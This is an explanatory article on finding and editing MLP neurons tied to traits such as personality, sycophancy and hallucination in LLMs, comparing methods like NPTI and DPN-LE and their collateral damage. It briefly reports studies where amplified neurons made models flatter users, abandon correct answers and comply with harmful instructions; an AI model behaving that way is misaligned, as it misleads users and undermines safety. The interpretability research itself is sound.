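# Locating behavioural traits in small sets of MLP neurons, and the damage done by editing many neurons

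## What a neuron, a trait and an edit are

Neuron-level trait editing changes how a large language model tends to write by altering the values of selected neurons in its feed-forward blocks. The tendency, called a trait, may be extraversion, flattery of the user, or a habit of inventing facts. Researchers look for neurons whose activity differs between text that shows the trait and text that shows its opposite, then raise or lower the values of those neurons. This usually changes the model's manner as intended, but it often also makes the model worse at tasks the edit wasn't meant to affect, such as arithmetic or factual recall. The size of that loss varies a great deal between methods.

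### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta that trait-editing studies often use, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its tokens average a little under four characters in English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, one token is picked and added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

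For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It starts as a stored representation of the token and then passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each token's vector separately. Each block computes a vector of 4,096 numbers and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

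### The MLP block and its neurons

Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated MLP block. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, give its formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

h = (σ(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

Here x is the normalised residual stream entering the block, and h is the vector that the block adds back to the stream. The matrices W₁ and W₃ each turn the 4,096 numbers of x into 14,336. The function σ, usually SiLU, maps z to z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero. The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. W₂ then turns the resulting 14,336 numbers back into 4,096.

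An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the 14,336-number vector that enters W₂. Its value for a given token is its activation:

aᵢ = σ(x·gᵢ) × (x·uᵢ)

where gᵢ is column i of W₁ and uᵢ is column i of W₃. The factor σ(x·gᵢ) is the neuron's gate value. Suppose x·gᵢ is 2 and x·uᵢ is −1.5. The gate value is then about 1.76 and the activation about −2.64. A positive gate value therefore does not guarantee a positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress this point: depending on the context, the same neuron can add a given vector to the residual stream or subtract it.

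Which vector that is follows from writing out the multiplication by W₂:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₄₃₃₆v₁₄₃₃₆

Each vᵢ is row i of W₂. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write their matrices the other way round, so for them it is a column, and they call it the neuron's output vector. A neuron has no other route to the rest of the model. If an edit raises the activation of neuron i by some amount δ, the block's output changes by exactly δvᵢ. Output vectors often have a recognisable meaning, too: *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, or *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022)

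 with its year of publication, found that many of them encode concepts a person can name, and that the block makes words related to those concepts more likely.

Every later block takes the altered stream as its input. Knittel and Pfister's decomposition gives the direct effect on a later neuron as δ times the dot product of vᵢ with that neuron's input weights, divided by a normalisation factor. In the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models they examined, most of these dot products are close to zero, and a small subset of earlier components was enough to keep a neuron's activation nearly intact. Changing one neuron's activation should therefore affect a few later neurons strongly and most of them hardly at all. But when thousands of neurons are changed at once, many small contributions can add up.

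Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of the three matrices, so the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's eight billion parameters. One per cent of the neurons is about 4,590, and 0.1% is about 460. Papers may give percentages per layer or of the whole model. For example, an edit to 0.5% of the neurons in each of 20 layers changes about 1,430 neurons, or 0.3% of the total.

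Papers also differ on which number they treat as the neuron's value. Deng and colleagues define a neuron on the gate side, as a column of W₁ followed by σ. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the value after the gated multiplication, as defined above. Both definitions refer to the same 14,336 positions in a layer, so the neuron counts are comparable even though the recorded values are not.

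### Traits

A trait is a stable tendency in what a model writes. The word comes from psychology, but using it doesn't imply any view about a model's inner life. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), for example, relates sycophancy to a six-factor scheme of human personality. It describes the factors as "an interpretable coordinate system" and explicitly does not call them psychological primitives of language models.

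Most work on personality neurons uses the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has a high and a low pole, so an edit can push a model in ten directions. The poles suit a neuron search because introversion, for example, is a distinct style of writing that researchers can prompt for as easily as extraversion.

Other traits have no such natural opposite, so researchers contrast them with their absence. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by reversing a position, validating a claim without good reason, or giving in when the user pushes back. Toxicity is insulting, threatening or hateful language. Hallucination is plausible-sounding output that is factually wrong or unsupported. Spotting a hallucination means checking the answer against the facts, while a reader can usually recognise the other traits from the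 text alone.

Traits overlap. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found neurons whose activity predicts hallucination and then amplified them. The models tended to accept more false premises, abandon correct answers more often when a user objected, and comply more with harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general "over-compliance", a readiness to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety. If that is right, an edit aimed at one trait may change several others, and whether those changes count as damage depends partly on how one named the target trait.

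### Edits

An edit can take place while the model runs, with software intercepting the activations of the selected neurons and replacing them with other values. The stored weights don't change, so turning off the interception restores the original model. Gao and colleagues multiply each selected activation by a factor between 0 and 3. Deng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also edit at run time. The edit strength, written γ, is the multiplier that sets how much each neuron's activation changes.

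A permanent edit changes the model's weights. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) zeroed or doubled activations at run time in BERT, an earlier language model. In separate case studies, they changed its weights to update or erase facts. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) locates the neurons relevant to sycophancy and then permanently edits them by fine-tuning.

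An activation edit that applies the same scaling or shift on every token can also be made by changing the model's parameters. Multiplying a neuron's activation by a fixed factor gives the same result as multiplying its output vector by that factor once and saving the new weights. Adding a fixed amount c to the activation is the same as adding the constant vector cvᵢ to the block's output, which a model could store as a bias. A conditional edit, such as lowering the activation to zero whenever it is positive, depends on the token, so no fixed rescaling or bias reproduces it.

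Neuron edits are closely related to steering vectors. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a trait as one direction in the whole activation space from methods that edit particular neurons or attention heads. Like steering, a neuron edit adds a vector to the residual stream, but that vector can only be a combination of the selected neurons' output vectors.

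### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Raising that neuron's activation to make the model more conversational would also add the same output vector when the model is writing a bibliography.

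Training can favour such neurons because they can give a lower loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

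A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Features whose directions are at right angles, and so do not overlap, can still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

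### Tests of unrelated abilities

Collateral damage is the loss of abilities that an edit was not meant to change. Five benchmarks recur in attempts to measure it:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve.
- HotpotQA asks questions whose answers require combining facts from more than one source.
- TriviaQA tests recall of general facts.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics.
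- IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required format.

Zheng and colleagues report both exact match and F1 for HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Exact match requires the answer to be the same string as the reference, while F1 gives credit for partial overlap.

### From one unit to thousands, and back

The idea that a single unit might control a property of text goes back at least to Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network on Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together, and fixing its value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Dai and colleagues identified about four MLP neurons per fact in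 BERT, and setting these to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. For personality, Deng and colleagues selected far more, around 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B. Later studies used smaller sets. Gao and colleagues predicted hallucination from less than 0.1% of a model's neurons, about nine in Llama-3.1-8B. Zheng and colleagues edited personality with about 710 neurons per direction, compared with the more than 21,000 they counted for the earlier personality method. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined the hallucination result and confirmed that such neurons predict and influence the behaviour, but found no support for the stronger claim that they alone encode it.

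If an edit moves each neuron i in a selected set by δᵢ, it directly adds the sum of the terms δᵢvᵢ to the residual stream in that layer. The damage could grow with the number of neurons edited. It could also depend on which neurons they are, since some output vectors matter to arithmetic and others may not, or on how far the edit moves each one. Zheng and colleagues edited fewer neurons than Deng and colleagues, chose them by a different rule and moved them by a different formula. A smaller loss on GSM8K could come from any of these changes, and separating their effects is the central problem in explaining collateral damage.

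## Preparing contrasting samples and recording activations

A search for trait neurons can only find differences between the two sets of samples it compares. If the sets also differ in something other than the trait, some of the selected neurons will track that other difference, and editing them may do damage without strengthening the trait. Deng and colleagues, with their method NPTI, and Zheng and colleagues, with DPN-LE, both searched Llama-3-8B-Instruct using text from the same dataset, but they recorded different quantities at different moments.

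### PersonalityBench

Deng and colleagues built the PersonalityBench dataset for this purpose. It has 180,000 items for finding neurons (about 36,000 for each Big Five trait) and roughly 90 more questions per trait for testing edited models. Each item pairs a description of a person with a question about a situation.

The descriptions address the model as "you". Psychologists divide each trait into narrower facets. Openness, for example, covers imagination, artistic interests, emotionality, adventurousness, intellect and liberalism. ChatGPT expanded the facets, or their opposites, into one short description for each of the ten poles. The researchers corrected these by hand, then gave them to ChatGPT as examples for writing more. Zheng and colleagues used 80 descriptions per pole.

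An extravert and an introvert may give much the same answer to an ordinary question, such as what they do at the weekend. Deng and colleagues therefore started from a 300-item personality questionnaire, IPIP-NEO-300, whose items describe specific behaviour such as visiting new places. ChatGPT combined these behaviours with everyday topics to write dilemmas of at least 100 words, each asking only what the reader would feel or do. The researchers told it to avoid words like "enthusiastic", which would hint at an answer. ChatGPT then looked for weaknesses in each question and revised it.

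Five undergraduates then checked 400 questions, half of them from the test set, and 50 descriptions. For each question, they judged whether people at opposite poles of a trait would respond differently, briefly described how, and looked for moral or emotional bias. A majority of them judged 90% of the descriptions valid, and between 90% (extraversion) and 99% (agreeableness) of the questions, depending on the trait.

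The raters saw about one in 900 of the items meant for finding neurons, and they judged the prompts, not the models' replies. Models vary in whether they take on the described personality. Deng and colleagues score each trait by adding a judge's marks for the two poles, so a model that ignores the description should get about 6 out of 10. With a ChatGPT-written description in the prompt and no edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 9.43, but Mistral-7B-Instruct got only 6.61 for conscientiousness. Mistral's replies in the "high" and "low" samples for that trait would therefore hardly differ, even though the prompts clearly would.

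### During the answer or just before it

NPTI has the model write an answer to every item. It measures each neuron's activation frequency, which is the share of generated tokens on which the neuron's gate value is above zero, and then scores the neuron by the difference in frequency between the two sides. The search took 0.11 seconds per question on one GPU, or a little over an hour for 36,000 questions.

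DPN-LE uses only the first 1,000 questions for each trait, in file order. It pairs each question with a randomly chosen high-trait description and, separately, with a low-trait one. Each prompt tells the model to immerse itself in the persona, then gives the description, the question and the final line "Response:". The model processes the prompt without generating any text, and DPN-LE stores the input to the down-projection W₂ at the last prompt token. This input contains each neuron's activation, including its sign and size.

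Every prompt ends in the same way, so any difference between the two sides at the last token must come from the earlier text, through attention. The model predicts the first word of its answer from this position, so the recording captures what the model is about to do, but only at that moment. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the model edited towards low agreeableness opens with "Ugh, really?". A neuron that merely promotes "Ugh" as an opening could differ strongly at the last prompt token and matter little afterwards, while a neuron that shapes the advice given three sentences later might not differ there at all.

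NPTI covers the whole answer, so it can pick up neurons that matter only after the opening words. But it records only whether a neuron was active on each token, so a gate value of 0.01 counts the same as a gate value of 5. It also doesn't record whether the neuron was adding its output vector or subtracting it. The answers differ in subject as well as manner, which can also affect the counts. If the extravert's answers mention parties more often, a neuron that responds to parties will have a higher activation frequency in those answers.

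Averaging activations over the answer would avoid some of these problems. *Persona Matters* (2026), which builds steering vectors for whole layers, computes three versions of each vector, using the prompt average, the response average, and the last prompt token, and uses the response version in its experiments. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) also averages over response tokens when measuring how strongly a model's activations point towards a trait. The same averaging would work for MLP neurons. It would keep the sign and size of the activations, which NPTI discards, and cover more of the answer than DPN-LE does.

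### Reading about a trait and expressing it

The main confound in both protocols is the persona description. For extraversion, one side of the comparison contains phrases such as "outgoing" and "enjoys social interactions", and the other contains "reserved" and "prefers solitude". A neuron that responds to text about social life would activate differently on the two sides even if it had no influence on how sociable the model sounds.

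Recording during the answer doesn't remove the problem, because the description stays in the context and attention can bring information from it into every generated token. Using many descriptions helps only with the effects of incidental wording. Under PersonalityBench's guidelines, raters judged whether a description reflected at least five of the trait's facets, so good descriptions of the same pole resemble one another by design.

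Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, give some evidence that neurons can help a model recognise a trait without giving much control over its output. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct read 60 short statements from a personality questionnaire and say which Big Five trait each one concerned. They recorded MLP neuron activations at the final token of the prompt and ranked the neurons by how well they singled out each trait. When they pushed the top 30% in layer 16 to extreme values, a linear classifier reading the model's internal state switched to the intended trait, in more than 80% of cases for some traits. Editing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the model's own answers. Even with edits to the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, the shift in answers reached only about 50% at best, and answers often moved to a trait that was neither the original nor the target.

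This evidence is indirect, because naming the trait in a statement is still a reading task, and the experiment didn't test whether the model's own writing became more extraverted. The experiment does show that neurons can separate traits very well yet give limited control over what the model says.

NPTI and DPN-LE change how the model writes, so some of the neurons they select must affect expression. It is unclear how many of the others respond only to the description. If many do, editing a smaller, better-chosen set could change the trait as much with less collateral damage.

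### Better contrasts

DPN-LE asks the same question on both sides of the contrast, so the questions can't cause a difference in activation, but the descriptions still can. One direct check would be to keep the description but tell the model that it is about somebody else. A neuron whose activation still differed by the same amount would be responding to the text of the description.

Researchers can also drop personas and label responses by their content. Gao and colleagues sampled answers to trivia questions, sorted them into correct and incorrect, and recorded activations on the tokens that state the answer. This removes the confound of describing a hallucinating model in the prompt, but it can introduce another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions with ten correct answers or none. This gives cleaner labels, but each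 question then appears in only one of the two groups, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects might look like a hallucination neuron.

For sycophancy, *A Few Bad Neurons* used pairs of prompts that differed in whether the user stated a false belief. Gemini wrote a response to each, and a judge model checked that one was sycophantic and the other wasn't. The judge makes the labels more reliable, but only one prompt in each pair contains a false belief, so a neuron might respond to the user's mistake rather than to the sycophancy. The recordings also show Gemma's neurons processing sycophantic text written by Gemini, not text Gemma wrote itself.

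*Persona Matters* uses five paraphrased versions of the instruction for each pole and keeps a response only if a judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. This excludes cases in which the model didn't follow the instruction. DPN-LE can't filter its samples this way because it records activations before the model has written anything. A stricter design would generate answers under a persona, keep those that pass the judge, then delete the persona text and record the activations as the model processes only the question and answer. The answers would still differ in vocabulary, but the persona text could no longer influence the recording.

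The choice of questions matters too. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, sorted PersonalityBench's questions into 30 topics and repeated NPTI's count for each one. Within a single trait, the most distant topics differed about as much as different traits did. Their measure probably exaggerates the differences, because it sets a neuron to zero if it falls below the selection threshold. A neuron just above the threshold for one topic and just below it for another therefore appears to differ greatly between them. Still, related topics gave similar results, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

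This is a concern for DPN-LE's 1,000 questions. The full set of 36,000 questions covers thirty topics, an average of 1,200 per topic, so if the file is grouped by topic, the first 1,000 could all come from one. A random draw would remove that risk. Zheng and colleagues list the representativeness of the samples as a limitation.

Finally, researchers should test the selected neurons on data not used to select them. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some of the highest scorers will have scored well by chance. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how well the most selective single neurons picked out a concept such as Paris. In one representative model, the separation was about 6 standard deviations on the data used for selection and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, it fell below the level they obtained for made-up concepts.

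A proper test of DPN-LE needs new descriptions as well as new questions. Each pole's 1,000 samples use only 80 descriptions, so each description appears about 12 times. If a neuron's activation depended only on the description, those samples would carry roughly as much information as 80 independent ones. The standard error of its effect size would then be about 0.16, compared with 0.045 for 1,000 independent samples.

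Applying the classifier to data from another source is a harder test. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on one trivia dataset and applied it to questions about things that don't exist. In five of six models, it identified hallucinations with 72% to 97% accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B its accuracy was 43.1%, worse than that of a classifier built on random neurons, although it had beaten random neurons by 14 points on ordinary trivia. The selected neurons also vary between datasets, which is relevant to whether the trait is located in them.

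### Which layers to search

Zheng and colleagues chose which layers to edit by inspecting plots of the recorded activations. For each layer, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations varied most, then plotted the high-trait and low-trait samples along them. The two groups formed separate clusters from layer 12 onwards in Llama-3-8B and from layer 14 onwards in Qwen2.5-7B, counting from zero, so DPN-LE edits layers 12 to 31 in Llama and 14 to 27 in Qwen.

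These plots show where the difference between the two sets of prompts becomes large. They don't show where an edit would change the model's behaviour, and the persona text may account for part of the separation. Earlier layers can also carry trait information in directions that vary less. By about a fifth of the way through the model, or around layer 6 in Llama-3-8B, Harada and Hamada's linear classifiers could identify which trait a statement concerned. They argue that other studies find personality signals later because recognising a trait happens early, while producing text that expresses it may depend more on later layers.

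To compare layers, Deng and colleagues edited the selected neurons for agreeableness and neuroticism in one layer at a time, then in five consecutive layers, then in all 32. The middle layers had the most influence on the trait score, but editing all layers worked best, so NPTI edits them all. This is partly to be expected, since editing more layers also means editing more neurons. The test doesn't show whether the early and late layers are worth including once collateral damage is considered.

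The number of selected neurons in a layer also does not establish which layers matter most. Deng and colleagues found personality neurons mainly in the deeper layers, even though edits to the middle layers had more effect. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of count for individual topics and found the highest concentration in the middle layers.

Another option is to choose the layer by its measured effect on held-out examples. Wu and colleagues did this for steering vectors in five Qwen3 models. With a fixed strength and a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through, they could steer 25% to 88% of concepts, depending on the model. When they chose both settings on held-out concepts, they could steer 71% to 100%, and the best layer was about 80% of the way through in every model. The second test also used a larger set of concepts, so the layer alone may not explain the improvement.

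The difference in layers also makes it harder to compare the damage done by NPTI and DPN-LE. NPTI edits the first 12 layers of Llama-3-8B, but DPN-LE does not. A change in an early layer passes through more blocks, so it has more chances to disturb unrelated computations. Running NPTI only on layers 12 to 31 would show how much of its damage comes from the early edits.

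## Scoring neurons by how their activations differ

Once the activations are recorded, each neuron gets a score for how differently it activates on the two sides of the contrast. Published methods mostly use one of four scores: the difference in activation frequency, the difference in mean activation, Cohen's d or AUROC. Each is calculated from that neuron's activations alone. The same neuron can rank high on one score and low on another, so the choice of score partly determines which neurons are edited.

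### Difference in activation frequency

NPTI's score is the simplest to compute. For each neuron i, Deng and colleagues subtract the share of tokens with a positive gate value in the low-trait answers from the share in the high-trait answers:

δᵢ = Prᵢ⁺ − Prᵢ⁻

A neuron with δ above 10 percentage points joins the high-trait set, and one with δ below −10 points joins the low-trait set.

SiLU never changes the sign of its input, so the score measures how often x·gᵢ is positive. Deng and colleagues plot one neuron from layer 15 that they selected for agreeableness. Most of its values are above zero when the model answers as an agreeable person, and most are just below zero when it answers as a disagreeable one. If these are gate values, some of the bunching near zero comes from SiLU, which never goes below about −0.28. The score works well for this neuron because zero happens to lie between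 its typical values for agreeable and disagreeable answers.

The score misses differences in gate values that don't cross zero. A neuron whose gate value averages 3 in the extravert's answers and 1 in the introvert's, and never drops below zero in either, has a δ of exactly zero. The score also ignores the other factor in the activation, x·uᵢ, which can be positive or negative. A neuron whose gate is always open could add its output vector throughout the agreeable answers and subtract it throughout the disagreeable ones, and NPTI would not select it.

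Subtracting frequencies also favours neurons that are often active. A neuron that goes from 50% of tokens to 61% passes the 10-point cut, while one that goes from 2% to 10% doesn't, although its frequency has risen fivefold. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) used the ratio instead when they searched for neurons tied to aggressive text in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They divide a neuron's two frequencies by their sum and compute the entropy of the resulting pair, which is low when the neuron is active almost entirely in one of the two sets of text. The 2%-to-10% neuron now ranks higher, with an entropy of 0.45, while the 50%-to-61% neuron has 0.69, almost the maximum of ln 2. The drawback is that a neuron active on 0.001% of tokens in one set and 0.01% in the other gets the same score as one active on 5% and 50%.

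### Mean difference

The mean difference is the neuron's average activation on the high-trait samples minus its average on the low-trait samples:

sᵢ = mean(aᵢ⁺) − mean(aᵢ⁻)

DPN-LE uses this score, sᵢ, which keeps the size and sign of the activation, unlike the frequency score. An MLP block's output is the sum of each neuron's activation aᵢ times its output vector vᵢ, so the average difference in that output between the two sides is the sum of the terms sᵢvᵢ. A neuron with a large sᵢ accounts for a large part of this difference, unless its output vector is short.

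The mean difference ignores how much a neuron's activation varies from sample to sample. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) use the same score to find neurons that respond to harmful requests, and they warn that a single extreme sample can produce a large value. With 1,000 samples per side, one activation of 500 raises that side's average by 0.5. More commonly, a neuron's activation varies widely for reasons unrelated to the trait, so a shift that looks large compared with those of other neurons is small compared with the neuron's own usual variation.

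### Cohen's d

Dividing by the neuron's own spread deals with that problem:

dᵢ = sᵢ / σ_pooled, where σ_pooled = √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the activation on the two sides. (When the two sides have different numbers of samples, the usual formula gives more weight to the larger one.) A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) lists the conventional labels as small for 0.2, medium for 0.5 and large for 0.8.

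A "large" effect of d = 0.8 still leaves considerable overlap between the activations of high-trait and low-trait samples. If both groups' activations are normally distributed with the same spread, a random high-trait sample has a higher activation than a random low-trait one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At d = 0.8 this is 71%, so the order is reversed in the other 29% of pairs. With equal numbers of samples in each group, the contrast accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of the neuron's variance, or about 14%. The other 86% comes from the question, the wording of the description and anything else that differs between samples.

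However, d does not reflect the scale of the activation. A neuron whose activation consistently moves from 0.010 to 0.012 can have the highest d in its layer and contribute almost nothing to the block's output.

### AUROC

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) grades neurons as toxicity detectors using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), a standard measure of classifier performance. This grading is part of AurA, the paper's method for reducing toxic output. The researchers ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a set of Wikipedia comments through each model and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each sentence, measured before the nonlinearity. They counted the outputs of all linear layers outside the attention blocks as neurons, including some units that are not MLP neurons in the sense used here.

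The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance always scores 0.5, even with four times as many non-toxic sentences. Earlier work on such "expert" neurons used the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level depends on the mix of the two classes.

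AurA treats every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 as an expert and scales its response down, more strongly the higher its AUROC. About half of all neurons with no relation to toxicity will score above 0.5 by chance, but AurA changes most of them very little. With 500 and 2,000 sentences, the standard error for such a neuron is about 0.014, so few of them would exceed 0.53, where AurA reduces the response by 6%.

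AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so one extreme activation can't distort it as it can a mean difference. But AUROC also ignores the size of the gap between the two groups of activations, so a neuron that barely separates them gets the same score of 1 as a neuron that separates them widely. Taking the highest activation per sentence tends to give longer sentences higher values, because they have more tokens. A difference in length between toxic and non-toxic comments could therefore raise or lower the AUROC of many neurons at once.

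### Three invented neurons

Suppose a search has to choose between three neurons. Neuron A has a mean difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, B has 1.0 and 2.0, and C has 0.9 and 0.6. The other scores also require assuming that the activations are normally distributed, with the same spread on both sides and the averages in the table below. NPTI counts gate values, which these figures don't include, so for simplicity the frequency score here counts how often the activation itself is above zero.

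| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, high-trait side | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Average, low-trait side | 0.25 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean difference | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Cohen's d | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Frequency difference (points) | 0 | 20 | under 0.1 |

Mean difference ranks the neurons B, C, A, and Cohen's d ranks them in reverse, A, C, B. AUROC gives the same order as d, because it depends only on d when the distributions are normal with equal spread. The frequency score ranks B first, and both A and C would fail NPTI's 10-point cutoff because their activations stay above zero on both sides.

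C shows how arbitrary that last result is. If its averages were 0.45 and −0.45, with the same spread, its mean difference, d and AUROC would not change, but the frequency difference would rise from almost nothing to 55 points.

C is also the most attractive neuron to edit. Its shift is nearly as large as B's, and the contrast accounts for 36% of its variance, compared with 6% for B. A is a very good detector of the persona, but moving it by its mean difference would change the block's output by only 0.05 times A's output vector. This is why it helps to use two scores together, as DPN-LE does by requiring both a large d and a large mean difference.

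The scores may disagree less on real neurons than on these. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features. It selects the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d between reasoning text and other text, and reports that AUROC and ratios of activation frequency gave qualitatively consistent results. This is some evidence that the scores agree, but these features are never negative and usually zero, so a feature that is active more often tends to have a higher average too. An MLP neuron in a gated block can be strongly positive or strongly negative and is rarely exactly zero, so this reason for the scores to agree doesn't apply to it.

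### Effect size is not significance

Zheng and colleagues label their effect-size criterion "Statistical Significance". They describe neurons with a large mean difference but a d below 0.8 as noise, which may differ "by chance rather than genuine personality association". This confuses effect size, which measures how far apart the two groups are, with significance, which concerns whether there are enough samples to rule out chance. With enough samples, even a tiny difference is significant.

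With n independent samples on each side, the t statistic for a difference in means follows directly from d:

t = d × √(n/2)

DPN-LE has 1,000 samples per side, so a d of 0.8 gives t = 0.8 × 22.4, or about 18. For comparison, a single test at the usual 5% level needs a t of about 2. The standard error of d leads to the same conclusion. In the formula that *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives,

SE = √((n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀)))

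which comes to 0.046 here. The 95% confidence interval for a measured d of 0.8 runs from about 0.71 to 0.89, nowhere near zero.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common way to allow for many comparisons, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B, this gives a level of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which requires a t of about 5.3. That corresponds to a d of 5.3/22.4, or about 0.24. Any neuron with a d above 0.24 therefore remains significant after correcting for every neuron in the model, including those in the 12 early layers that DPN-LE does not search.

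Neuron B, with d = 0.5, has a t of about 11, so its difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A cut at d = 0.8 would still remove it, along with other neurons whose difference is real but modest compared with their other variation. There may be good reasons to remove such neurons.

Each side reuses 80 descriptions, which can reduce the effective sample size. For a neuron that responds only to the description, the effective sample is 80 per side, and a d of 0.8 gives a t of about 5. This is just short of the Bonferroni threshold, which would require a d of about 0.88. Even with this smaller sample, if none of the 458,752 neurons had a true difference, the expected number reaching 0.8 by chance would be about 0.5. Most neurons also respond to the question, so their effective sample is closer to 1,000.

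Liang and colleagues similarly call the neurons above their cutoff on Cohen's d "significance-based", and they call a mean difference statistically significant if it is more than two standard deviations above the average for its layer. The second measure compares a neuron with others in its layer, so it would select roughly the same share of each layer however many samples they had collected.

Renaming the criterion wouldn't change which neurons DPN-LE selects, but the name affects what readers conclude from the selection. A real significance test would let far more neurons through, because the two sets of prompts differ in so many ways. The surviving neurons would have some claim to be the true personality neurons if the cutoff removed chance findings, but that isn't what it does. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2's activations on Melville's story *Bartleby, the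 Scrivener* with those on GPT-4's imitation of it. Of 32,768 neurons in the later layers, 27,122 differed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 1,640. The study is weak, because it gives the largest d as 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, and its text chunks overlap. But the general pattern is to be expected when two bodies of text differ in vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation, and persona prompts with opposite descriptions differ at least as plainly.

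### What the scores leave out

All four scores are computed from the neuron's activations and leave out its output vector vᵢ. The neuron affects the rest of the model only through vᵢ.

How much a neuron changes the block's output depends partly on the length of its output vector. Suppose neuron B has a mean difference of 1.0 and an output vector of length 0.5, while neuron C has a mean difference of 0.9 and an output vector of length 1.5. B's mean difference then changes the block's output by 0.5 and C's by 1.35, so C has the larger effect despite its smaller mean difference. The scale of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's input weights uᵢ by ten and dividing its output vector by ten leaves the model's computation unchanged but makes the neuron's mean difference ten times larger. A search that keeps the largest mean differences might then select a neuron that it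 would otherwise have excluded. This rescaling doesn't change Cohen's d, AUROC or the frequency score.

The sign is also arbitrary, since Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves a neuron's behaviour intact. The flip reverses the sign of the mean difference and of d, which would move the neuron from DPN-LE's high-trait set to its low-trait set. The set a neuron belongs to therefore doesn't show whether its output vector promotes the trait. The flip doesn't change the edit's effect, because the edit moves the neuron by a multiple of sᵢ and the product sᵢvᵢ stays the same.

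Gao and colleagues include the output vector's length in their measurements for this reason. They argue that a neuron can have a high activation and a negligible effect on the block's output because of the weights that follow. In place of the raw activation they record the neuron's contribution, which *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, writes as

|aᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖ / ‖h‖

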